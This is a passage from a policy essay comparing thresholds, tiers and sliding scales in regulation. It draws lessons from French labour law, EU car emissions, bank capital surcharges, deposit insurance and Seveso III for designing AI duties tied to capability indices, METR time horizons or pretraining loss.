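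Politicians and economists have often cited the study's estimate of the total cost, 3.4 percent of French GDP. The figure falls to 1.3 percent if wages can drop freely to offset the duties, and the difference is mainly due to unemployment. Output lost because firms are the wrong size accounts for only 0.02 percent of GDP. The rest of the 1.3 percent is the cost of the duties themselves, such as staff time and lawyers. A slope that imposed the same total burden would have removed the cluster of firms with 49 employees, but probably saved only a small part of the money.

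The pile of firms just below 50 employees may not consist of firms that stayed small. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt the headcounts from social security records, which list employees one by one, and the pile disappeared. Close to the threshold, the share of firms that under-reported their headcount rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent. A false headcount carried no real penalty, since the firm's tax bill did not generally depend on it. Under-reporting also seems to have helped firms avoid setting up a works council, since the share of firms with one jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent where declared size reached 50, but did not jump where actual size reached 50.

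Askenazy and colleagues conclude that the economic cost may be smaller than earlier studies found. Garicano and colleagues had also tried social security data and reported similar estimates, because their result depends mainly on the lower line above 50 and much less on the pile. The cost therefore remains in dispute, but the evidence that firms responded to the threshold is much firmer, whether by hiring fewer people or by miscounting them.

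In Japan, manufacturers made some cars heavier to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets. The Japanese standards are less strict for heavier vehicles, and the target falls in steps, so a car just below a step can qualify for an easier target by gaining a few kilograms. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, compared the number of vehicles at each weight with the smooth distribution expected without steps. They estimate that manufacturers made 10 percent of vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars use more fuel, which works against the purpose of the standards, and are more dangerous to people outside them. By a rough calculation based on the value of the lives lost, the added weight cost Japan about $1 billion a year.

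The steps had a reasonable purpose, since any given target is harder to meet with a large car than with a small one. In simulations, weight-based targets cost less overall than a single target for every car. A single target cost even less if companies could trade credits, because those that could improve most cheaply then did more of the improving. In a later version of the paper, Ito and Sallee (2015) attribute 30 percent of the weight-based policy's total cost to the distortion of weight.

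Nobody could run either study on frontier AI because there are too few models. The French study covered 200,000 manufacturers, while only a few dozen AI models were above even the EU's threshold in mid-2025. Bunching would show up as a cluster of models just under the threshold. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, but this isn't evidence of bunching, since better training methods are enough to explain low totals.

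### What a slope changes

To see the effect of each form, suppose a law uses a capability index, the full set of duties costs a developer $10 million, and each extra point on the index adds $2 million to the developer's profit.

| Form | Cost of the duties | Scores that developers avoid | Furthest anyone holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $10 million from 100 upwards | 100 to 105 | 5 points |
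| Tiers | $2 million more at each of 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108 | The first point above each step | 1 point |
| Sliding scale | $1 million per point above 100, up to $10 million | None | Not at all |

Under the threshold, a developer that could reach 104 would gain about $8 million by moving up from just under 100 but would owe $10 million, so it stays below 100. The tiers also make a total of five points on the scale unattractive, but no developer gives up more than one point to avoid a step. Under the sliding scale, every extra point brings in more than it costs, so no developer has a reason to stop.

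The scale does, however, halve the reward for every point between 100 and 110, so it replaces the threshold's strong incentive to stop at one score with a weaker incentive across that whole range. Suppose another developer would earn only $500,000 from each further point. Once past 100, it would keep improving its model under the threshold but would stop under the scale, because each point would cost it $1 million. A few such developers might cluster at exactly 100, where the charge begins.

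Ito and Sallee write the general rule as e ≥ σ(a) + κ, where e is a car's fuel economy, a is its weight or size, σ(a) is the part of the target that varies with a, and κ is a constant. The hidden reward for making the car slightly bigger is proportional to the slope of σ at that point. In Japan the slope is zero almost everywhere and extremely steep at the steps. The United States' standards for 2012 used a smooth line based on a car's footprint, the area of the rectangle between its tyres. Over the sloping part of that line, each American manufacturer gains a little from making a car larger, but has no particular footprint to aim for. Economists usually estimate that the waste from such an incentive grows with the square of its strength, so a weak incentive spread over many cars tends to do less damage than a strong one applied to a few.

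Whether this is wasteful depends on what the law measures. Nobody wanted Japanese cars to be heavier, so the added weight was a pure loss. But if the duty rises with the harm, the legislature wants developers to hold back, as with a tax on pollution. It would be a good result if a developer limited its model's ability to help design a pathogen in order to avoid more safety work. A scale based on general capability would discourage useful abilities along with dangerous ones. One based on training compute would push developers towards methods that use less of it, which would not necessarily make their models safer.

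A formula with a slope can also contain a cliff by accident. Garicano and colleagues describe a penalty in the US Affordable Care Act for firms that have more than 50 full-time employees and do not offer health insurance. The penalty is $2,000 per employee, not counting the first 30. A firm with 50 employees pays nothing, but a firm with 51 pays for 21 of them, or $42,000. Each further employee adds $2,000. If the formula left out the first 50 employees instead, the fifty-first would add $2,000, the same as each later one. In a sliding scale, the amount owed should be zero where the duty begins.

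### A test for drafters

Four questions cover most of what matters in choosing between the forms.

| Question | Favours a threshold | Favours a sliding scale |
|---|---|---|
| How does harm rise with the measured quantity? | It leaps at a known point | It rises gradually |
| What does an accurate measurement cost? | A lot, compared with the duty | Little, or someone already makes it |
| How many parties does the law cover? | Very many, each with little at stake | Few, each with a lot at stake |
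| Can the duty come in amounts? | No | Yes |

Tiers suit the cases in between, such as a duty that comes in packages or a measure too coarse to support a finer scale.

A duty that does not come in amounts cannot follow a slope, so a "no" to the last question settles the matter whatever the other answers are. The question has to be asked separately for each duty, because related duties can differ. A French firm must have a works council once it reaches a threshold, and it must then give the council a minimum budget set as a share of the payroll. In AI law, permission to release a model is all or nothing, as the council is, but the required hours of outside testing can vary by degree, as the budget does.

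Measurement is costly, but it is a small expense compared with what large developers spend. Even $1 million of additional testing would have added less than one percent to the cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run in 2024. The same amount could put a start-up out of business, which is a good reason to exempt small developers from the scale.

Because there are few frontier developers, an agency could examine every model closely. By Kaplow's reasoning, their small number also weakens the case for writing any formula in advance, because the agency could decide what each company must do, model by model. But developers commit very large sums before a model exists, and they need to know by then roughly what the law will require of them. An agency that negotiates separately with a few powerful companies may also give in to them. These seem good enough reasons to prefer a formula, though a drafter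 with more faith in the agency could reasonably choose a standard and let the agency decide case by case.

For AI, the hardest question is how harm rises. Arnold and Bernardo expect emergent capabilities, which smaller models lack and which can appear with little warning, to be most likely in the models trained with the most compute. Abilities can also appear suddenly when progress is steady. If a dangerous project has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the project in about 12 percent of attempts (0.9²⁰). At 95 percent per step, it will succeed in 36 percent of attempts, and at 99 percent, in 82 percent. A regulator tracking individual steps would see only a modest improvement while the share of completed projects rose sharply.

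Expected harm across a whole population may rise gradually as a model improves, even though each attempt either works or fails. Some people who want to do harm need help with one step and others with fifteen, so each improvement in the model enables a few more of them. The argument is weaker for a model that acts alone, or for a disaster that needs only one success.

A drafter who cannot tell whether harm will rise gradually or suddenly can provide for both. Duties that come in amounts, such as testing, can rise along a slope that starts low enough that its exact starting point matters little. A specific ability that would sharply increase harm, such as carrying out a biological attack from start to finish, can have its own threshold, based on a test of that ability. A compute threshold would be a poor substitute, because nobody can say in advance how much compute will produce that ability.

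## Laws outside AI that already use sliding scales

Governments have written formulas into binding law for decades. The European Union's limits on car emissions, the extra capital that the largest banks must hold, American deposit insurance premiums and European controls on chemical sites all use a graded measure. Only some of these rules also impose a graded duty, and the differences between them help to explain when a sliding scale is practical.

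### Car emissions in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) limits the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) that each manufacturer's new cars emit, in grams per kilometre. The limit varies with the weight of the cars. For 2020, the formula for each car was

95 + 0.0333 × (M − 1,379.88)

where M is the car's mass in kilograms. A manufacturer's target was the average of the results for all its new cars. The 95 is the target for the EU's whole fleet, the 1,379.88 is a reference mass, and the slope of 0.0333 means that an extra 100 kg raised the target by 3.33 grams. Unlike Japan's weight-based standards, the line has no steps.

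A manufacturer that exceeds its target pays €95 per excess gram for each new car it registered. A company whose cars weighed 1,500 kg on average in 2020 had a target of 95 + 0.0333 × 120.12, or 99 grams. If its cars averaged 101 grams, it owed €190 per car, or €95 million for 500,000 cars. If they averaged 99.1 grams, it owed €4.75 million. The payment starts from zero at the target, so it doesn't jump when a manufacturer goes slightly over.

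Volkswagen announced in January 2021 that its group had missed its 2020 emissions target by about half a gram and that it expected to pay more than €100 million. The sum was large but proportional to the narrow miss. Average emissions from new cars fell by about 12 percent in 2020, as the market share of electric and plug-in hybrid cars roughly tripled. The penalty formula doesn't explain all of this fall, because governments were subsidising electric cars and the regulation counted each car below 50 grams as two cars that year, up to a cap.

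The slope gives manufacturers a small incentive to build heavier cars. For a company over its target, an extra kilogram per car raises the target by 0.0333 grams and saves about €3.16 per car, before counting the extra fuel the heavier car burns. The regulation limits this incentive by updating the reference mass to match the cars people buy. In 2022 it rose to 1,398.50 kg, which made the target for a car of any given weight 0.62 grams stricter. If all manufacturers add weight, the reference mass eventually rises to match, but a company that adds weight faster than its rivals still gains.

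From 2025, the calculation of the slope starts with the straight line that best fits the mass and emissions of every new car registered in 2021. This saves legislators from guessing a number, but it ties the slope to the mix of cars registered in that one year. Electric cars are heavy and have no tailpipe emissions, so enough of them would flatten the line or even make it slope downwards.

Legislators have amended the numbers more than the structure. In 2023 they set the fleet target for 2030 at 55 percent below the 2021 level, and the target for 2035 at zero. In 2025 they gave manufacturers more time by replacing the yearly tests for 2025 through 2027 with one test of the three-year average. A company that sells the same number of cars each year therefore owes nothing if it is 3 grams over its target in 2025, on target in 2026 and 3 grams under in 2027. Manufacturers can also average their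 emissions together by forming a pool, which the law treats as a single manufacturer.

Even this scale has thresholds. A manufacturer with fewer than 1,000 new cars a year is exempt, and one with fewer than 10,000 can apply for a target based on what it can achieve. Until 2028, manufacturers with between 10,000 and 300,000 new cars a year can apply for another type of target.

National authorities record every new car and send the data to the European Commission by the end of February each year. The Commission publishes provisional results by the end of June, manufacturers have three months to report errors, and the final figures come out by the end of October. The emissions figures come from laboratory tests, and a car can emit more on the road. The EU has therefore collected fuel consumption data from devices inside new cars since 2021. The Commission must report by the end of 2026 on whether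 it could use such data to correct manufacturers' average emissions from 2030.

A new test can also give the same car a different result. When the EU moved to a new laboratory procedure in 2021, it had to convert each manufacturer's target using the results of that company's 2020 cars under both procedures. Drafters who refer to an AI benchmark should expect the same problem when a new version replaces it, and should provide for a period in which developers run both versions.

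### Capital surcharges for the largest banks

Regulators classify eight American banks as globally systemically important, meaning that the failure of any one could damage the wider financial system. A surcharge requires these banks to fund more of their business with capital, mainly shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal from March, explains how the current rule sets the surcharge and how the central bank wants to change it.

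Each bank calculates two scores. The first uses twelve indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. The bank divides each indicator by a world total, multiplies by a weight and by 10,000, and adds up the results. A bank with 5 percent of the world total for size, which has a weight of 20 percent, gets 0.05 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 100 points for size. A bank with 130 points or more counts as systemically important.

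The second score uses fixed coefficients in place of world totals, and it replaces the category for services that are hard to replace with one for short-term borrowing from other institutions. Each score leads to a surcharge, and the higher surcharge applies. For a second score of s, the surcharge as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are) is

1.0 + 0.5 × ⌊(s − 130) ÷ 100⌋

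where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The score rises almost continuously, but the rounding cuts it into bands of 100 points. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 629 must hold an extra 3.0 percent, or $30 billion. At 630 it must hold $35 billion. The bank still owns this money, but it has to raise it from shareholders or retained profits instead of borrowing it. If it falls short, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

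The Federal Reserve chose wide bands in 2015 so that modest changes in a bank's business would not usually change its surcharge. It now reports that banks' second scores tend to cluster just below the top of a band, especially at the end of the year. Studies it cites found that some systemically important banks, in the United States and abroad, report lower indicators at year end than at other times. One found that systemically important American banks cut the face value of their derivatives at year end by more than other banks did, a comparison that matters because many banks do less business in December for ordinary reasons. These year-end changes can also disrupt some markets where financial firms borrow from each other.

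Two features of the rule encourage this behaviour, and a drafter should treat them separately. First, the rule uses bands, so a single point is worth $5 billion of capital to a bank at a boundary. Second, it measures many indicators only on December 31, so a bank can shrink them for a few days and let them grow again in January. A smooth scale would remove the boundaries but not the incentive to shrink at year-end, and it might spread that incentive to more banks, because every bank would gain something from a lower score on that day.

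The Federal Reserve proposes to change both. Banks would report averages of daily or monthly values, and the second score would have bands of 20 points, each adding 0.1 percentage points to the surcharge. The bank in the example would hold $32 billion at a score of 629 and $33 billion at 630. A bank with a score in the middle of an old band would keep the same surcharge.

The proposal would keep the largest jump, from no surcharge at 129 points on the first score to at least 1.0 percent at 130. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is at least $10 billion. The first score would also keep its 100-point bands, so that the American rule stays close to the international standard.

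Fixed coefficients have caused a slower problem. The second score multiplies dollar amounts by coefficients that have not changed since 2015, so inflation and economic growth raise it even if the banks' share of the financial system stays the same. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' combined second score rose by 18 percent, while their first score fell by 3 percent. The Federal Reserve wants to divide most of the coefficients by 1.2 and then adjust them every year for economic growth. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Campbell, Flowers and colleagues, 2026), a note from a trade body for the largest American banks, argues that this would only partly fix the problem.

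Banks disagree about how to calculate the score. The current rule divides a bank's weighted short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. A bank with $200 billion of such funding gets 70 points if it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and 140 if it has $500 billion. The Federal Reserve wants to count the funding alone, because the larger bank's failure would force just as many asset sales. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase and Bank of America raised concerns about this change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed it. The rule's designers meant short-term funding to make up 20 percent of the second score, but it came to about 30 percent, partly because they had little data when they set the multiplier.

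AI developers would have similar reasons to argue over the weights in a capability index. A developer whose model is strong in coding and weak in biology would want biology to count for more, since that would lower the model's score.

Smoothing the bands would not change the overall level of the surcharges much, but the rest of the package would lower it. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* reports that the average surcharge is expected to fall from 2.7 to 2.3 percent. The rule was still not final on December 1, 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that she expected it shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Federal Reserve is withdrawing a 2023 proposal that also contained narrower bands. For now, the 100-point bands remain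 in force.

### Premiums for deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, protects depositors when a bank fails, and banks pay premiums to fund this. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) recounts that every bank paid the same rate for nearly 60 years, so careful banks subsidised reckless ones. After a wave of bank failures in the 1980s, Congress told the agency to base premiums on risk.

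In 1993, the FDIC began setting banks' deposit insurance premiums by risk, using a table with nine cells. It sorted banks into three groups by capital and three by their supervisors' ratings, and charged them from 23 to 31 cents a year per $100 of deposits. If a healthy bank's total capital ratio slipped from 10.0 to 9.9 percent, its rate rose from 23 to 26 cents. For a bank with $500 million of deposits, that raised the annual bill from $1.15 million to $1.3 million.

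The agency kept the range narrow because it worried that charging a weak bank for its full risk could help push the bank into failure. As a result, it undercharged the weakest banks and overcharged the safest. A charge for risk in AI could create a similar problem if it left a struggling developer with less money to spend on reducing that risk.

The table then had almost no effect for about ten years. Once the insurance fund reached a certain size, the law barred the FDIC from charging banks with good ratings and plenty of capital. More than 95 percent of banks therefore paid nothing, despite differences in risk among them. Congress removed the restriction in 2006. An exemption elsewhere in a statute can cancel the effect of a carefully graded duty.

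In 2016 the agency moved all established small banks, those with less than $10 billion of assets, to a formula. Until then, the riskier ones had paid one of three fixed rates, according to a memo from the FDIC (2016). As LegalFix's *§ 327.16*, a copy of the regulation, sets out, the new rate uses seven financial ratios and a weighted average of the supervisors' ratings. It has the form

rate = U + m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + m₈x₈

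in which the x's are the eight measures, the m's are fixed multipliers, U is a constant, and the result must stay between a minimum and a maximum. To take an invented multiplier, suppose the rate rises by one cent per $100 for each percentage point of a bank's assets that consists of bad loans. If that share goes from 2.0 to 2.1 percent, a bank that pays premiums on $500 million owes another $5,000 a year.

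*FDIC Issues Final Rule on Small Bank Deposit Insurance* (ABA Banking Journal, 2016) reports that a worse capital level or rating now raises a bank's premium somewhat, whereas it used to cause a jump. The article describes two remaining irregularities. Asset growth raises the premium only above 10 percent a year, which creates a bend in the premium schedule but no jump. The rule also caps the premium according to the supervisors' rating, so a downgrade can raise the cap and cause a jump for a bank already paying the maximum. According to the article, the FDIC expected 93 percent of small banks to pay somewhat less, but that figure doesn't measure whether banks took fewer risks.

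The multipliers are based on past bank failures. *Appendix A to Subpart A of Part 327*, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation's technical appendix, describes using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the chance that a bank will fail within three years. The method needs data on many failures, and the FDIC had dealt with hundreds over two crises. It had decided against estimating the chance of failure for an earlier pricing system because so few banks had failed between the early 1990s and 2006.

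AI regulators are in the position the FDIC was in then, or a worse one. They have incidents to study but no long series of catastrophes, so they could not derive a formula's weights from actual losses. The weights would rest on expert judgment, at least at first, and a statute should make them easy to revise.

The bank formula also includes judgment. In 1993 the agency considered using only figures from banks' public accounts, but decided against it because examiners who visit a bank learn things the accounts leave out. It also kept the capital ratios, so that a weak bank could lower its premium by improving a number it could see. There is therefore a precedent for a score that mixes test results with an inspector's rating, and a smooth formula can include subjective inputs.

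Under the FDIC's (2023) assessment rules, a bank's quarterly bill is the amount on which it pays premiums multiplied by its rate. A bank that disagrees with its risk assignment has 90 days to request a review, though it must challenge the supervisors' ratings through a different process. It must pay the bill in the meantime, but if it wins, it gets the difference back with interest. A refund can correct the mistake because the consequence is money. If a regulator wrongly delayed an AI model's release by six months, a later decision could not restore the developer's lost time.

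### Chemical sites under Seveso III

The EU's Seveso III directive of 2012 covers about 12,000 sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. An annex sets a lower and an upper quantity for each substance or type of substance. The quantities are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia.

Many sites hold several substances, each below its own limit. The directive deals with them by adding fractions:

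q₁ ÷ Q₁ + q₂ ÷ Q₂ + … ≥ 1

where each q is the amount on the site and each Q is the limit for that substance. Take a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia. Neither amount reaches its lower limit, but 6/10 + 30/50 = 1.2, so the site is in the lower tier. With the upper limits, the sum is 6/25 + 30/200 = 0.39, so the site stays out of the upper tier.

Operators in the lower tier must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Those in the upper tier must also prepare a safety report and an internal emergency plan, among other duties. The sum is as finely graded as a bank's score, but the directive uses it only to determine whether the total has reached one.

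Some of the duties could have followed the sum more closely, for example by requiring more frequent inspections as the sum rose. Instead, the authorities must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless they have drawn up an inspection programme based on the hazards at each site. The directive also requires the prevention policy to be proportionate to the hazard, which leaves the operator and the inspector to judge what the formula does not determine.

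Operators count the largest quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time. Emptying a tank on December 31 therefore makes no difference, which closes the gap that the banks used. An operator can leave the regime by keeping less chlorine on the site all year, which also makes the worst possible leak smaller. However, more frequent deliveries may move some of the danger onto the roads.

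Upper-tier sites can still have serious accidents. The fertiliser factory in Toulouse that exploded in 2001, killing about 30 people, was in the upper tier under the previous directive. The EU responded by extending the rules to more kinds of ammonium nitrate, the substance that exploded.

Adding fractions is attractive for AI because it combines measures that have no common unit. A law could divide a model's result on each dangerous-capability test by a reference level for that test and add the fractions. But this assumes that reaching half the reference level on each of two tests is as dangerous as reaching the full level on either. That is a fair approximation for two toxic gases in neighbouring tanks, but nobody has shown that it holds for biology and hacking. The directive adds health, physical and environmental hazards separately, and an AI version would probably have to add only results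 from tests for the same kind of harm.

### Units, payments and AI

| | Cars | Bank surcharges | Deposit insurance | Seveso III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who measures** | Manufacturers test, states record, the Commission calculates | Banks, under the Federal Reserve's rules | Banks report, examiners rate, the FDIC calculates | Site operators, with inspections |
| **How often** | Yearly, with one three-year average for 2025–2027 | Yearly, with many indicators as of December 31 | Quarterly | Largest amount at any time |
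| **Unit** | Physical (grams, kilograms) | Constructed score | Constructed score | Physical (tonnes), turned into fractions |
| **Consequence** | An emissions target, and a payment for missing it | Capital to hold | Payment | Conduct |
| **Form** | Straight line | Steps, with smaller ones proposed | Slope between a minimum and a maximum | Two thresholds |

Whether a law measures something physical does not reliably predict how smooth its scale is. The car regulation has the smoothest scale, and it does count something physical and charge money for it. But deposit insurance premiums are nearly as smooth, even though they are based on an artificial score that combines accounting ratios with examiners' opinions. Seveso III has only two steps, although a tonne of chlorine is easier to count than anything in a bank's score.

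In these four cases, the kind of consequence a law imposes predicts whether it uses a sliding scale or a threshold better than the unit of measurement does. The consequence doesn't have to be a payment. The car regulation mainly requires manufacturers to keep their fleets' emissions below a target that itself follows a slope, and they pay only if they fail. A bank's surcharge is money that the bank keeps. Like a premium, these duties come in amounts, while a safety report does not. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the AI laws described earlier fit the pattern, since some of them scale fines and none scales a duty to publish or report.

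The unit of measurement matters more for upkeep. The coefficients in the banks' second score went out of date within a few years, and the banks now dispute one of its parts. The EU had to convert its car targets when the emissions test changed, but the targets were still measured in grams.

AI capability has no physical unit, and most duties in AI law require conduct rather than payment. A capability index resembles the FDIC's bank score, since somebody has to choose the tests and weights and keep revising them. The FDIC's formula suggests that drafters can work around the lack of a physical unit if the law gives an agency the power and the data to maintain the score. The type of duty is harder to work around. Where the required conduct does not come in amounts, a drafter who wants a sliding scale has to add a payment, such as a fee that rises with the score and funds government evaluations.

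But a payment can't replace the other duties. The EU can let a manufacturer pay for its excess emissions, average them over three years or pool them with a rival's, because a gram of CO₂ does the same harm whichever car emits it. Releasing two harmless AI models does not offset releasing one that can help build a biological weapon, and a fee set in advance would in effect sell permission to release it. For abilities like that, a threshold like Seveso's is more suitable, even though duties change abruptly when it is crossed.

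## Choosing a measure of capability

A fee that rises with a model's capability requires a numerical measure of that capability. The main candidates are capability indices, pretraining loss and the *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Researchers use all three to track progress, which is a less demanding use than setting a company's legal duties.

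A legal measure needs a stable unit, so that a score of 150 means the same ability next year as today. Scores must be comparable between developers, or companies with equally capable models would owe different amounts. The score must exist before the duty falls due, which is hard when the duty applies during training. Someone other than the developer must be able to check it. The measure also needs a known relation to harm, since charging more for each point makes sense only if each point brings more danger. Training compute does fairly well on all of these except the last.

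### Capability indices

A percentage score on a single benchmark is the simplest measure of capability, but it stops tracking improvement once models score near the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, came out in 2020. The best model at the time, GPT-3, scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent by 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2 percent in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 percent without cheating. A fee charged per percentage point would have risen steeply until 2023 and then barely changed, even though models kept improving.

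Anson Ho and colleagues proposed a way round this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

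C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. Scores follow a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce a large table of known scores.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1. The curve predicts a score of 50 percent for a model at 140, 73 percent for one at 150 and 95 percent for one at 170. Moving from 140 to 141 adds 2.5 percentage points, but moving from 170 to 171 adds only 0.4. A test therefore separates models near its difficulty much better than models far above it. When models become too capable for one test, harder tests can replace it, and the scale continues as long as some models have taken both the old and new tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference note on the method, a model can get a score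 from any subset of the tests.

The equation determines only relative positions. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving α. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, as Celsius has the freezing and boiling points of water. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is at exactly 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, is at exactly 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between them, or about three weeks of progress at the frontier, based on the trend of 16.6 points a year that Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites from Epoch AI.

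Each point multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor, about 1.1 in the example. The units are equal in that sense, but equal steps in those odds may not be equal steps in usefulness or danger, so Lewis's objection to multiplying a duty by the score still applies.

Adding tests or models to the index requires refitting the curves, which can change existing scores. The two fixed models keep their scores, but others may move, and those far from the fixed points tend to move most. Suppose the estimated gap in ability between the fixed models is 2.0 on the underlying scale, and a newer model is another 2.0 above GPT-5. The newer model then scores 170. If harder tests raise the estimated gap between the fixed models to 2.2, and the newer model's lead over GPT-5 stays at 2.0, its score drops to about 168. With a fee of $1 million per point, its developer would save nearly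 $2 million without changing the model. On Epoch AI's trend, the leading models of late 2026 would score about 170, since Gemini 3 Pro already scored 154 in November 2025. A statute would have to specify which fit of the index counts.

A law would also have to specify who runs the index. Anthropic has its own version, which covers about 300 models and uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because few results link the internal and external tests. The two versions still give some older models similar scores. Anthropic's version gives 137 to GPT-4.5 and 149 to o3, both OpenAI models, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Epoch AI gives them 137.2 and 146.8. At $1 million a point, the difference for o3 would be worth more than $2 million.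 A law would therefore need one body to run the tests and fit the curves for everyone.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability in a more familiar unit. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

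chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is 50 percent for any β. This is the same logistic curve as in the index, with the logarithm of h as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. But here the difficulty comes from timing people, whereas in the index it is inferred from the models' results. Adding models to the data therefore does not change the scale they are measured on.

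A horizon of 12 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks in METR's set that take a skilled person 12 hours. People often misread it to mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it can take over any job that takes a person that long.

METR usually reports the horizon at 50 percent, where the estimate depends least on the exact shape of the curve. A law may need a different rate. If β is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours has an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and a 99 percent horizon of about 7 minutes. A hospital that wanted to leave the model unsupervised would care about the 99 percent horizon. An attacker who can check each attempt and try again may accept a 10 percent success rate, at which the horizon is 108 hours. Two models with the same 50 percent horizon can also differ at other rates. If β were 0.5, the 80 percent horizon would be 45 minutes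 rather than 3 hours.

Measured time horizons have risen quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast much too conservative. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to nearly 60 hours by November.

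With growth this fast, it matters whether a formula uses hours or doublings. Over those nine months, a fee of $1 million per hour would have risen from $12 million to almost $60 million, while a fee of $1 million per doubling would have risen by a little over $2 million.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them, and the best models could already do nearly all the tasks in its set. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

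By November, METR was reporting as a headline finding that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as well as improving (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks to the set that would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended.

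Adding very long tasks and open-ended tasks makes the time horizon a less attractive measure. Timing five experts on a 60-hour task would take 300 hours of skilled work, so evaluators have to estimate how long the longest tasks take. Open-ended work has no automatic check for success, so a person has to judge it. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can evidently be far better at coding than at work that calls for judgment, and a single time horizon doesn't show the difference.

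A test on which models score close to the maximum can still show that a model has *at least* a certain level of capability, but it can't show that the model falls short of a dangerous level. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers rely partly on such upper bounds on risk to justify releasing their models. Under a sliding scale, all models that can do the hardest tasks would get similar scores and face similar obligations, even if their capabilities differed greatly.

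The time horizon and the index also give different estimates of the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that the best index score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, while the time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster in October of that year. The SAFE AI Act draft would allow limits on how fast capability may grow, and under such a limit the choice of measure could determine whether a company has to stop.

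### Pretraining loss

Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. To measure loss, a laboratory runs a model through text it has not seen in training and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, up to p_N, the loss is

L = −(1 ÷ N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

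A token adds 0 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 100 percent, 0.11 at 90 percent, 0.69 at 50 percent, and 4.6 at 1 percent. Perplexity is e^L, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A laboratory can calculate loss as soon as pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning starts and usually long before release. Loss also falls when training methods improve, an effect that a compute total doesn't measure. Tenobrus, a METR employee whom thezvi quotes, thinks loss is much better than compute for this reason, since efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

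The differences in loss between OpenAI's models are small. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

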